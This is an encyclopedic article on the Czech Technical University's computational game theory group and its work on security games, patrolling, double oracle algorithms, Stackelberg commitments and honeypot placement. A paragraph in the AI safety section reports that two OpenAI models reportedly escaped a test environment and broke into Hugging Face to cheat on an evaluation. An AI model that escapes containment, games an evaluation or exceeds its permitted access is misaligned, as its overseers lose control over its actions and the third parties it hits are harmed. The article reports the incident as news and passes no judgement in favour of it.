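# Computational game theory and security games at the Czech Technical University's AI Center

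## The Prague group, its partners and the games it studies

Computational game theory is the branch of computer science that designs algorithms for making good decisions against others who are trying to do the same. A game in this sense is any situation in which each participant's result depends on what the others do, such as poker or a contest between a guard and a thief. The game theory group at the Czech Technical University in Prague works mostly on games with many successive moves in which the players cannot see everything, and it applies its algorithms mainly to security.

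Czech Technical University's departmental summary, *Computational Game Theory*, divides the work into basic and applied research. In the basic research, the researchers look for faster algorithms for standard kinds of game and for new models that make particular kinds easier to solve. In the applied research, they model a real problem as a game, adapt an algorithm to it and test the resulting strategies in computer simulations. The summary lists network security, transportation networks and military operations as areas of application.

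### People and money

The group belongs to the university's Artificial Intelligence Center, part of the Department of Computer Science at the Faculty of Electrical Engineering. Michal Pěchouček founded the center in 2000 according to his curriculum vitae, *Michal Pěchouček* (2025), or in 2001 according to the center itself. The center was part of the Department of Cybernetics until 2011. More than 70 researchers now work there on games, robotics, automated planning, machine learning and cybersecurity. Pěchouček still directed the center in January 2026, when the Czech president appointed him rector for four years from 1 February (Czech Technical University, 2026). That November, he spoke as rector in Czech Radio's *Matematika je pod brutálním útokem AI. Univerzita by měla rozumět budoucnosti* (2026), a programme about AI's effect on universities.

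Viliam Lisý leads the game theory group, and his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp is also a rough history of the group. Between 2008 and 2010 he wrote, usually with Pěchouček and often with Branislav Bošanský, about searching for good moves in large simulations with many hostile agents. In 2011 he published on patrols, with one paper on guarding moving targets and another on choosing routes through hostile areas. He began publishing on computer networks in 2012. Around 2015 he took up poker and its algorithms through a collaboration with the University of Alberta, which dblp lists as his second affiliation. His latest papers in dblp, from 2023 to 2025, combine game solving with neural networks.

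Bošanský, the other long-standing senior figure, is a docent (associate professor) at the same faculty. He and Lisý share doctoral students. According to the faculty's pages on them, *doc. Mgr. Branislav Bošanský, Ph.D* and *doc. Mgr. Viliam Lisý, MSc., Ph.D*, Bošanský supervises Petr Tomášek with Lisý as specialist adviser, and Lisý supervises Ondřej Kubíček with Bošanský as specialist adviser. Tomášek's thesis, like that of Bošanský's earlier student Karel Horák, deals with games of no fixed length in which a player sees only part of the situation. Kubíček studies how programs can learn to play large games with hidden information. Lisý's other students include David Milec, who works on opponents who play imperfectly, and Michal Šustr, who works on algorithms for large two-player games.

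Tomáš Kroupa's work at the center is more mathematical. According to his AI Center profile, he focuses on continuous games and cooperative models. In a continuous game, a player chooses from a continuum, such as any price or any amount of effort, instead of a finite list of moves. Cooperative models concern what groups of players can achieve together. Most of the group's security work involves finite lists of moves and no cooperation between the sides.

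Both the Czech and US governments have funded the research. In *Viliam Lisý*, Lisý lists two grants that he led. The Czech Science Foundation funded a project on solving hidden-information games during play, from 2018 to 2020. The Office of Naval Research Global, which sponsors research abroad for the US Navy, funded one on tuning intrusion detection against a rational adversary, from 2013 to 2015. The center reports more than 15 years of funding from the US Department of Defense.

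The group also has close ties to the antivirus maker Avast. In November 2019 the company announced a joint AI and cybersecurity laboratory on the university's campus, with Avast funding the research (Avast, 2019). Pěchouček became Avast's chief technology officer that year. An Avast biography describes Lisý as a principal scientist there while he led the university group. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues, 2024) still lists two affiliations for both Lisý and Bošanský, the AI Center and Avast, which was by then part of the company Gen.

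### One guard and two targets

A very small game can introduce most of the vocabulary. A defender can guard one of two targets. Target A is worth 3 and target B is worth 1. An attacker picks a target without seeing which one is guarded, and gains its value if it is unguarded and nothing otherwise. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is *zero-sum*.

If the guard protects A, the more valuable target, every night, the attacker goes to B and gains 1. Suppose the guard instead stands at A with probability p and at B otherwise. An attack on A then earns 3(1 − p) on average, since it succeeds only when the guard is away, and an attack on B earns p. Both attacks earn 3/4 when p is 3/4. With a smaller p the attacker would get more than 3/4 at A, and with a larger p more than 3/4 at B, so any other plan is worse for the guard against an attacker who chooses the better target.

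A *mixed strategy* is a plan that chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities. The attacker's *best response* to a given strategy is the reply that gains it the most. Here the attacker also has a mixed strategy, which is to go to A one time in four and to B three times in four. The guard then loses 3/4 on average wherever it stands. The guard's and attacker's strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its plan alone. The attacker mostly goes for the less valuable target because the guard is mostly at the more valuable one.

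*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this. It is how much more a best-responding opponent earns against the strategy than it would at equilibrium.

| Guard's strategy | Attack on A earns | Attack on B earns | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at A | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Always at B | 3 | 0 | 9/4 |
| Half the time at each | 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| At A with probability 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

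Choosing by a fair coin toss is worse than always staying at A. Randomizing helps only with the right probabilities, and the task is to compute them.

The same reasoning gives a short formula for more targets, and *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker-Defender Attrition Game* (Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott, 2025) sets it out in a general form. If the attacker loses nothing when an attack fails, the guard must protect a target of value R with probability 1 − v/R, where v is the attacker's expected gain, the same at every target. With one guard, the probabilities must add up to 1. For values 3 and 1, (1 − v/3) + (1 − v) = 1, so v = 3/4, as before.

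In practice, the formula can fail when one target is worth much less than the others. Suppose three targets are worth 3, 3 and 1. Equalising the attacker's expected payoff across all three would require v = 6/5 and a negative probability of guarding the third, which is impossible. The guard should instead split its time evenly between the first two. The attacker then expects 3/2 from attacking either of those and only 1 from attacking the third, so leaving the third unguarded gives the attacker no advantage.

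This holds even if the attacker knows the odds. An attacker who has watched for months and knows that the guard is at A three nights in four, but not where the guard is tonight, still earns 3/4. The best strategy for the defender to reveal in this way is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, and in a zero-sum game it gives the defender the same result as a Nash equilibrium.

### Games with many moves

The guard and the thief each act once. Patrols and network intrusions go on for longer, and the natural way to describe them is an *extensive-form game*. This is a tree in which each branching point is a position where a player must move, each branch is an action, and each end gives the payoffs. In the example, the tree starts with the guard's choice between A and B, and each branch leads to a position where the thief chooses.

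The attacker cannot tell those two positions apart, so they form one *information set*, and the attacker must act the same way in both. If the attacker could see the guard, each position would be a separate information set, and the attacker would always strike the unguarded target. The guard's best option would then be to stand at A and lose 1. Concealment therefore reduces the defender's loss in this game by 1/4, from 1 to 3/4.

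In an account of his research aims, Lisý explains that poker and the board game Scotland Yard have such hidden positions, while chess and go do not. In hidden-information games, a player has to infer what the opponent knows from the opponent's actions and avoid revealing its own secrets through its own. Lisý adds that the best strategies in different positions are closely interconnected. For example, the guard can sensibly stand at B one night in four only because he stands at A on the other three, so the right choice for one night depends on the choices for the others. A chess program, by contrast, can analyse the current position without considering how the game reached it. Lisý argues that hidden-information games matter more for applications, since patrolling, network security, inspections, auctions and negotiations almost never give the participants a full view.

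Longer games are much harder to solve. Suppose a guard chooses between two posts on each of ten nights and learns every morning whether there were footprints. A complete plan has to name a post for every possible record of footprints so far. There are 1,023 such records, so there are 2 to the power of 1,023 plans, a number with 308 digits. No computer can assign a probability to each. The guard can instead assign probabilities to the choices in each situation he might face, defined by his own past posts as well as the footprints. There are only 349,525 of these situations, which is manageable, but every further night multiplies the count roughly by four. Much of the group's work is about avoiding that growth. The *double oracle* method, for example, starts with a few plans and adds others only when they prove useful.

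### The security-games community

The guard's problem is a small *security game*, a model in which a defender spreads limited protection over targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. The computer scientist Milind Tambe and his collaborators made the study of these games a field of its own. Their usual model gives each side two payoffs per target, one if it is attacked while protected and one if it is attacked while unprotected, so the attacker's gain need not equal the defender's loss. According to Iqbal and colleagues, such models have been used for airport patrols, air marshals, port security and wildlife protection. The Prague group has no comparable record of deployed patrol systems, and the department's description refers to simulations.

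The fielded models mostly had many targets but a single attack, while the Prague group's games had fewer options at each step but many more steps. Adding steps can change which defence is best. In a one-shot game, covering a target normally makes it less attractive to attack. Iqbal and colleagues show that this can reverse when a successful attack destroys the target and the attacker expects to return. The attacker then loses its future profits from that target, and if those are large enough, it does better to strike a covered target, which will probably survive. In their example with three assets and two rounds, the defender may do best to leave some of its protection unused.

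Joint papers brought the traditions together. The most productive collaboration was with Christopher Kiekintveld at the University of Texas at El Paso, who co-authored fifteen of the publications that dblp lists for Lisý between 2012 and 2023. These include the group's main papers on the double oracle method, studies of border patrols, and a long series on defending networks with decoy machines called honeypots. Kiekintveld therefore shares the credit for much of what people call the Prague approach to security.

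Thanh Nguyen, Bošanský and two others dropped the one-attack assumption in *Tackling Sequential Attacks in Security Games* (2019). The paper models an attacker who strikes several times, sees the effects and plans ahead, and a defender who moves resources in response. According to a 2020 follow-up paper, the existing algorithm could handle at most two attacks. The follow-up recast the zero-sum version as a one-sided partially observable stochastic game, which has no fixed length and in which one player sees the full situation and the other only part of it. This approach handled larger cases, though mainly in a simplified variant that restricts how the defender can move resources.

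Bo An, in Singapore, was the group's partner for work on attackers who make mistakes. He wrote three conference papers with Lisý and Jakub Černý in 2020 and 2021, two of them also with Bošanský, on playing well against an opponent who is more likely to choose better actions but does not always do so. Bošanský also wrote a paper with Tambe, An and X. Wang in 2019 on security games in which the players' actions change the value of the targets. The group's partners in Alberta contributed techniques first developed for poker. Lisý, Trevor Davis and Michael Bowling applied one of them to security games with several moves in 2016. A year later, Lisý and nine co-authors published DeepStack, the first program to beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em.

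Much of this community meets at GameSec, the annual Conference on Decision and Game Theory for Security, where the group has published since 2012. The Czech Technical University and Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh, jointly organised the twelfth conference, according to the call for papers for GameSec (2021). Bošanský and Petr Benda were the Prague members of the six-person organising committee, which also included Cleotilde Gonzalez of Carnegie Mellon and Charles Kamhoua of the US Army Research Laboratory. The conference took place online because of the pandemic. Bošanský was also one of the four editors of the proceedings, *Decision and Game Theory for Security* (2021), which contain 20 papers chosen from 37 submissions. The organisers added a special track on human behaviour, reasoning that people behave in more complex ways than game theory traditionally assumes when it treats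 them as maximising their gain.

### Links to AI safety

The group's connection to AI safety is slight. Lisý's publications up to November 2025 include work on fooling and hardening malware detectors, but none on the risks of advanced AI as such. He has discussed the AI Action Summit in Paris, European regulation and the Czech national AI strategy on television, according to news items from the Czech Technical University.

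In July 2026 Lisý commented on a real containment failure. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test* that, according to OpenAI, two of its models had left a controlled test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The evaluation was meant to measure how well the models find software vulnerabilities, and the researchers had switched off safeguards for it. Czech Technical University's *AI Models on the Run. Viliam Lisý Comments on the OpenAI Incident* reports his comments to Czech Television. He said the case was unusual because nobody had given the models the task of escaping, and they escaped and broke into a company to finish the task they did have. He added that such software attacks much as a human would, but far faster.

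Vojtěch Kovařík, a former member, published with Lisý from 2013 to 2025, mainly on the theory of games with hidden information or simultaneous moves. He now lists AI safety as his specialisation on the academic directory PhilPeople. With Christiaan van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson he wrote *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?*, which considers the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a powerful enough system pursued it to the extreme. The three take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, but list conditions that a formal model must meet to be of any use in assessing it.

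## Computing patrols and other strategies a defender can commit to

The guard in the two-target example can use the same odds every night because the targets stay where they are, but a patrol boat protecting ships at sea has to vary its odds over time as the ships move. *Computing Time-Dependent Policies for Patrolling Games with Mobile Targets* (Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues, 2011) extended patrolling models to moving targets, such as ships in waters with many pirates or ground vehicles that a drone watches over.

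The model represents the area as a graph, a set of places joined by links. In each turn the patroller follows a link or waits, and the targets follow a timetable that both sides know. The patroller's plan gives a probability for every move from every place in every turn. It ignores how the patroller got there, which keeps the number of probabilities manageable. The attacker knows these probabilities and can see where the patroller is, so it can wait for the best combination of position, turn and target. An attack takes d turns and fails if the patroller reaches the target within that time.

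The patroller's plan has to depend on the turn because the right move from a given place changes as the targets move. A patroller that chooses its moves with the same probabilities every turn must spread its visits over every place a target ever passes.

To find a good plan, the computer needs the chance that the patroller catches an attack. The chance of reaching the target in one turn is the probability of stepping to the place where the target will be next. For h turns, the calculation works backwards:

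chance from i in exactly h turns = sum over x of (probability of stepping from i to x) × (chance from x in exactly h − 1 turns, starting one turn later)

Here x runs over all places except the target's next position. Adding the results for 1 to d turns gives the total chance of a catch. When all targets are worth the same, the best plan maximizes the lowest such chance over all positions, turns and targets.

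The formula is hard to optimise because it multiplies unknown probabilities together. Such problems are generally NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly, and a standard optimiser can settle on a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. The defender can still use such a plan, because the paper proves that a rational attacker cannot reduce the defender's payoff below the value computed for it. Starting the search from the best fixed-odds plan gave much better results than starting from random plans.

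The tests used two equally valuable targets and one patroller, who moved twice as fast as they did.

| Map and movement of the targets | Turns per attack | Chance of a catch, fixed odds | Chance of a catch, odds that change by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid, targets approach and separate | 8 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 4×4 grid, targets approach and separate | 9 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 4×4 grid, targets keep their distance | 9 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
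| Grid with holes, targets approach and separate | 9 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

The value 0.50 recurs because the patroller often cannot protect both targets and picks one at random. In the last row, the optimiser found a fixed route that always catches the attacker. On a 5×4 grid, computing the improved, changing plan took almost 15 hours of processor time, compared with 55 seconds for the fixed one, so the method was far from ready for use on a real stretch of sea.

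Later researchers worked on both weaknesses. *Solving Adversarial Patrolling Games with Bounded Error*, by Brázdil, Řehák and colleagues, is about finding patrols with a guaranteed limit on the error. The paper was a collaboration between Bošanský and Masaryk University in Brno. In the United States, Xu, Fang and colleagues, including Tambe, reported that earlier algorithms for several moving guards and targets failed to scale, and proposed a framework built on oracles, which are fast procedures for finding a best response. The Prague group had also been using oracles, for a much wider class of games.

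### Adding strategies only when they help

Most possible strategies play no part in a good solution. The double oracle method, which Brendan McMahan, Geoffrey Gordon and Avrim Blum published in 2003, takes advantage of this. It solves a *restricted game* in which each side has only a few strategies, then looks for each side's best response among all strategies in the full game. If a best response improves the result, the method adds it and solves the restricted game again.

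Suppose the guard has a third target, C, worth 0.5, in addition to the two worth 3 and 1. The method can start from "guard A" and "attack A".

| Round | Guard may use | Attacker may use | Attacker's gain in the restricted game | Attacker's best response in the full game | Guard's best response in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0 | B, gains 1 | A, loses 0 |
| 2 | A | A, B | 1 | B, gains 1 | B, loses 0 |
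| 3 | A, B | A, B | 3/4 | A or B, gains 3/4 | A or B, loses 3/4 |

Round 1 adds "attack B" and round 2 adds "guard B". In round 3 both sides play the equilibrium of the two-target game. Attacking C would earn only 1/2, even though nobody guards it, and the guard would lose 3/2 by standing there. Neither side can improve, so the method stops with the exact solution and never adds C. The true value always lies between the last two columns, so the gap between them shows how far off the method could still be in each round.

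In games with many moves, a player can have so many complete plans that adding them one at a time is impractical, as it would be for the guard with ten nights of footprints. In *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2014) instead add *sequences*, which are far fewer than plans. A sequence is the list of actions that one player has taken so far, each tied to what the player knew when taking it.

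The probabilities of sequences must satisfy linear equations. For example, if the guard starts at A with probability 3/4 and then sees footprints, the probabilities of the sequences that continue to A and to B must add up to 3/4. Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel showed in the 1990s that a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve exactly, can therefore find the equilibrium. But the program grows with the game tree and soon exceeds the computer's memory. The Prague algorithm builds the program only for the sequences it has added.

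A strategy for the restricted game has no instructions for positions outside it, so the algorithm fills them with a default action, such as the first on a list. The restricted game can also break off at a position where the player to move has no permitted action yet. The algorithm provisionally values that position at what the player would get by following the default against a best-responding opponent. This value can be too low but never too high, because the algorithm might never correct an overestimate. The actions that would reveal the error are bad for the player, so they would never appear as a best response.

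The search for a best response goes through the original game tree and skips branches that cannot affect the result. It is much easier than solving the game because only one side makes decisions. The algorithm stops when both sides' best responses earn exactly the value of the restricted game. Bošanský and colleagues prove that it always stops after finitely many rounds and that the result is an equilibrium of the full game.

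They tested it on three kinds of game. In a border search, an evader tries to cross a map while avoiding two patrols, which may find its tracks. Phantom tic-tac-toe is tic-tac-toe played without seeing the opponent's marks. The third was a simplified poker. The times below are for the fastest version of the algorithm, which in each round adds strategies for the player whose bound is looser, running on a single processor thread with 10 gigabytes of memory.

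| Game | Complete linear program | Double oracle | Share of each player's sequences used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Border search, seven turns, hardest map | 352 s | 21 s | 13% (evader), 0.25% (patrols) |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | out of memory | 4.9 hours | 0.65%, 0.20% |
| Simplified poker, up to four raises | 278 s | 183 s | about 1.8% each |

In phantom tic-tac-toe, a better ordering of the moves alone cut the time to two hours. The algorithm also had an advantage over counterfactual regret minimization, the approximate method behind the strongest poker programs, when an exact answer was needed. In the border search, counterfactual regret minimization quickly came close to the exact answer but then slowed down, and after an hour its error was still 0.016 in a game worth −0.333 to the evader.

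The method was weakest on poker. The complete linear program was often faster on small versions, and as the number of bet sizes grew, it stayed faster until it ran out of memory. Poker equilibria use more sequences, and because the games are shallow, each round adds few useful ones. The paper's conjecture is that long games suit the method better, but exactly which games do is left as an open question. The gain in memory is therefore better established than the gain in speed.

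### How many rounds the method can need

Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that double oracle can need an enormous, though finite, number of rounds. In their example, two players each name a whole number below 2 to the power of k. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. Both players should name the highest number allowed. But if 10 is the highest number in the restricted game, the best response is never more than 11, so double oracle raises the highest number by at most one per round. With k = 30 and a random start, it needs hundreds of millions of rounds. The game still has a short description, because the players can choose their numbers one binary digit at a time without seeing each other's digits. Its equilibrium uses a single strategy for each player.

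The proof concerns the original method, which adds complete plans. Zhang and Sandholm note that the Prague version needs a number of rounds at most polynomial in the size of the game tree. This is an improvement, but the tree may be huge, and the number contest has 4 to the power of k endings when drawn as one. Their bound for the original method on game trees, however, assumes that the method breaks every tie in the least helpful way. In practice, the original method usually finds strong strategies within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to list.

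Other researchers have replaced the linear program, which becomes slow once the restricted game is large. McAleer, Wang, Baldi and Fox used counterfactual regret minimization instead in their Extensive-Form Double Oracle (XDO), and showed that the number of rounds grows only linearly with the number of information sets. But XDO halves the permitted error every time it enlarges the game, and halving the error takes about four times as many steps. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* that after k enlargements the work has therefore grown by a factor of 4 to the power of k. Their Periodic Double Oracle checks for best responses at regular intervals, which makes the total work polynomial. Users must tune this interval by hand, so Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a version that adapts it automatically in *Sample-Efficient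 Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games*.

Two papers from 2026 try to reduce the number of rounds. *CAP-DO* uses machine learning to propose the starting strategies for a family of related games. It keeps the original stopping test, so a poor proposal slows the computation but cannot produce a wrong answer. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* chooses more carefully which strategies to add. It proves that, for one family of games, the expected number of rounds is at most four when the equilibrium uses a single strategy, but it describes a bound for general games as challenging. Nobody can yet predict how long double oracle will take on a new game, a question the Prague paper raised twelve years ago.

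### Committing when interests are not opposed

All of this assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain. But an attacker may want publicity while the defender wants to protect lives. The defender can then do better by committing to a strategy than by playing an equilibrium. In the following game, the leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

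| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players choose at once, the leader plays Up, which gives the leader a better result whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays Left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to Down, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 3. Committing to a fair coin toss between Up and Down makes the follower indifferent between Left and Right, and if the follower then chooses Right, the leader gets 3.5 on average. This is a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour.

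The commitment works only if the follower sees and believes it. A follower who expects Up will play Left, and the coin toss then earns the leader 1.5, less than it would have earned by playing Up.

The usual form of double oracle cannot find this solution. If it starts from Up and Left, it stops at 2, because Up is the leader's best response to Left and Left is the follower's best response to Up. Down is useful only because it changes what the follower does, and a best response treats the follower's current choice as fixed.

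Sequential games are more complicated because a leader can also commit to threats at positions the players never reach. Finding the best commitment is NP-hard in general when information is hidden. In *Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2016, Jiří Čermák, Bošanský, Karel Durkota, Lisý and Kiekintveld first solve an easier game in which the leader can also send the follower recommendations about how to play. In games without chance events, this takes a single linear program. If its solution contains a definite recommendation everywhere, the follower needs no messages and the solution is also a Stackelberg equilibrium of the original game. Otherwise the algorithm rules out some of the random recommendations and tries again. The algorithm was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

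In *Incremental Strategy Generation for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, presented at the 2018 conference on Economics and Computation, Černý, Bošanský and Kiekintveld returned to the idea of starting with a small game and expanding it. One version of their algorithm is exact. Another builds a much smaller game without guaranteeing an optimal solution, but in the experiments it usually found an optimal or nearly optimal commitment.

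### Attackers who make mistakes

The perfectly rational follower is the least realistic part of these models. The usual replacement is a quantal response, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes happen. If option j is worth U(j) to the attacker, the attacker chooses it with probability

P(j) = exp(λU(j)) / sum over all options k of exp(λU(k))

The sensitivity λ measures how strongly payoffs influence the attacker's choice. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. If the guard stands at A three nights in four and otherwise at B, attacks on A, B and C are worth 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. With λ = 2, the attacker chooses them with probabilities of about 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23 and gains 0.69 on average, compared with 0.75 for a perfect attacker.

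The guard can exploit these mistakes further by standing at A 82% of the time, which lowers the expected loss to 0.66. But a perfect attacker would then go to B and gain 0.82. Relying on a model of human error reduces the defender's loss a little if the model is right, but can increase it by more if the model is wrong.

Computing the best commitment against such an attacker, a *quantal Stackelberg equilibrium*, is hard because the defender's payoff is a fraction with exponentials in both the numerator and the denominator. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Černý, Lisý, Bošanský and An developed in 2020 to handle this in one-shot games. The algorithm guesses a value v and looks for the strategy that maximizes the numerator minus v times the denominator. If the maximum is positive, the strategy earns more than v, and its payoff becomes the next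 guess. If the maximum is zero, v is the optimal payoff. The method has explicit error bounds, and the 2020 paper reported close approximations several orders of magnitude faster.

In 2021 the same four researchers turned to sequential games, where the attacker can err at every decision. In Rahman and colleagues' summary, the problem is NP-hard, but a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, can approximate the solution. The 2021 paper gives a guaranteed limit on the approximation error and again reports a speed-up of several orders of magnitude, this time over a general-purpose optimiser.

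Recent work suggests that even small departures from rationality can matter. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) call a commitment unstable if the follower has another equally good response that leaves the leader worse off. They prove that in almost all games the best commitment is stable if it is a single action and unstable if it is random. The coin toss above is unstable because Left is just as good for the follower and gives the leader 1.5 instead of 3.5. The usual remedy is to change the odds slightly. If the leader plays Down 51% of the time, Right is strictly better for the follower and the leader can expect 3.49.

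But that helps only against a follower who notices very small differences. A follower with λ = 2 would still play Left almost half the time, leaving the leader with about 2.5, whereas always playing Down would earn the leader 2.76. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because responses that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. Much of the Prague group's patrolling work therefore avoids it, but the group's work on general Stackelberg games can be affected.

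Rahman and colleagues, including the group's long-standing partner Kiekintveld, measured the effect in a model of decoys on a 16-machine network. Real networks contain many duplicates, such as a main server and its backup, and the classical commitment left five machines equally attractive to the attacker. It relied on the attacker choosing one that suited the defender, but a quantal attacker spread its attacks evenly over all five. Planning for a quantal attacker gave better results in all 144 comparisons across four versions of the game, even when the defender had misjudged λ.

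The paper's headline gains of 46% to 175% need caution because they come from a separate series of tests that rescaled the payoffs for each setting. In the main 16-machine game, the gain was 0.03 to 0.49 points on a loss of about 77. In a version with an older scoring system for vulnerabilities, however, the classical plan was expected to lose 63 but lost about 80. The size of the problem depends on how much the tied targets differ for the defender. The classical plan did slightly better against attackers who usually make the exact best response.

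Besides making errors, attackers can differ from the standard model in their attitude to risk. In *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026), Arunesh Sinha lets each player have its own risk attitude and shows that even approximating the best commitment is then NP-hard. In experiments with data from Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, more cautious poachers spread their attacks over more places, and the best patrols moved accordingly. A defender who does not want to rely on any particular model can instead plan for a limited amount of arbitrary deviation. MATCH, a method by James Pita and colleagues, does this and can outperform quantal planning when the estimate of the attacker's behaviour is poor.

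## Defending computer networks against an attacker who adapts

Network administrators often do not know whether there is an intruder. Some sophisticated attackers stayed inside a network for several years before the defenders noticed, according to Horák's doctoral thesis, *Scalable Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games with Limited Partial Observability* (2020). Much of the Prague group's network research concerns *honeypots*, decoy machines that help expose intruders. Legitimate users have no reason to touch a honeypot, so anyone who does is probably an intruder. The honeypot raises an alarm, wastes the intruder's time and lets the defenders study the intruder's methods.

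Convincing decoys, or honeypots, are expensive, so the defender has to decide which machines to imitate. *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks* (Píbil, Lisý and colleagues, 2012) treated this choice as a game. Píbil and colleagues observed that plenty of research already covered how to build honeypots, but less covered how to use them strategically.

The trade-off appears in a hypothetical network with one real database, worth 10 to an attacker, and one real workstation, worth 4. The attacker knows how many decoys of each kind there are but not which machines they are, and gains nothing by attacking one. The first decoy should imitate the database, because an attack on a database then earns only 5 on average. The second should also imitate the database, which lowers that average to 3.33 and makes the workstation, at 4, the better target. A third fake database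 would leave the attacker's best result at 4, whereas a fake workstation would reduce it to 3.33.

### Choosing decoys with attack graphs

Real intrusions take several steps, and a decoy can interrupt any of them. *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games* (Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, IJCAI 2015) describes the possible steps with an *attack graph*, which links facts, such as "the attacker can reach the internal network", to actions. Each action requires certain facts and, if it succeeds, makes others true. Each action also has a probability of success, a cost that the attacker incurs even if it fails, and a list of the types of machine it touches. Some facts bring the attacker a reward. The program MulVAL can build the graph from ordinary vulnerability scans, and public severity scores help estimate the costs and probabilities.

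The defender moves first and adds decoys by copying the configurations of real machines. The attacker then chooses the best plan, knowing the number and type of the decoys. If x of the z machines of some type are decoys, the attacker's first contact with that type has probability x/z of hitting a decoy, which ends the attack.

To evaluate a set of decoys, the defender needs to know the attacker's best plan, including what the attacker would do after each success or failure. Finding this plan is NP-hard. The algorithm explores the possible outcomes and works backwards from the ends. It stores the result for every situation, because the same actions in a different order often lead to the same situation. It also skips branches that cannot be optimal. For example, if two actions have the same effect and neither can touch a decoy, the attacker should first try the one with the higher success probability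 per unit of cost. The algorithm also skips a branch if its reward would be too low even if actions were free and there were no decoys.

On one test network with 41 possible actions, this took less than a second, compared with 3,348 seconds for SPUDD, a general-purpose planner. On another network, with only 36 actions but more workstations, it took 406 seconds, compared with 1,951 for SPUDD. The running time therefore depends on a network's layout as well as its size.

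The algorithm chooses the decoys by trying every allocation and reusing stored results. In Durkota and colleagues' model of a small business network, a database was worth 5,000, a server 2,500, a VPN gateway for remote access 2,000 and a workstation 1,000. A decoy cost 2% of the value of the machine it copied. The best single decoy imitated the server, even though the database was worth twice as much, because attackers had to pass through the server to reach the database. The second decoy imitated the VPN gateway, and the third imitated the database. Six decoys were best overall, and placing decoys at random led to roughly twice the loss.

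These results depend on estimates that an administrator could easily get wrong, so Durkota and colleagues computed the defence from one set of values and tested it against another. With six decoys and errors of up to 30% in every estimate, the defender could have done 17% better on average. Errors in the success probabilities did the most harm, while errors in the attacker's costs had little effect.

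These experiments used model networks with partly random costs. The paper concludes that the method "can be deployed in real-world networks", but leaves that for future work. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) criticised the work for using a network of only 20 hosts and not analysing larger ones. This criticism is only partly fair, because identical machines count as one type and the number of types matters more than the number of hosts. The 2015 paper did measure how running time grew with the number of types, but it tested only six to eight, and the time grew exponentially with both types and decoys. *Partially-Observable Security Games for Automating Attack-Defense Analysis* (2022) reports a faster method, which analyses a network with about 53 vulnerabilities in under a second, but it uses yes-or-no outcomes instead of expected losses, so the two methods solve slightly different problems.

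The group turned to approximation for harder cases. *Approximate Solutions for Attack Graph Games with Imperfect Information*, by Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows exactly how many decoys there are. Durkota's doctoral thesis (2018), which covers this line of work, developed further algorithms that give up exact solutions to handle larger networks. For one of its problems, the thesis also compares optimal strategies with human behaviour, a check that most of the group's network models lack.

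### When the attacker can see everything

In an attack graph game, the defender sets up the decoys once. A defender who can keep moving them plays a game with no fixed end and never sees the full situation. If the attacker also has incomplete information, each side has to consider the other's beliefs, the other's beliefs about its own beliefs, and so on. Some questions about such games are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. According to Horák, one early exact method could compute only about four moves ahead, even in trivial games.

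The Prague researchers avoided this difficulty by assuming that the attacker sees everything except the move the defender is about to make. This makes the problem a one-sided partially observable stochastic game. Horák, Bošanský and Pěchouček published the first version of the algorithm for solving these games in *Heuristic Search Value Iteration for One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2017). Horák, Bošanský, Kovařík and Kiekintveld developed it further in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2020), which appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

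The defender's knowledge in such a game can be summarized as a *belief*, which gives a probability for each possible state. After every turn, the defender updates the belief by Bayes' rule, using its own move, what it observed and the strategy it expects the attacker to use.

Suppose an intruder is on machine A with probability p and on machine B otherwise. The defender can inspect one machine and earns 1 for finding the intruder. Inspecting A earns p on average and inspecting B earns 1 − p, so the value of the game to the defender is the larger of the two. Its graph against p is V-shaped, with a height of 1 where the defender knows which machine the intruder is on and 1/2 where both machines are equally likely. This function is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph.

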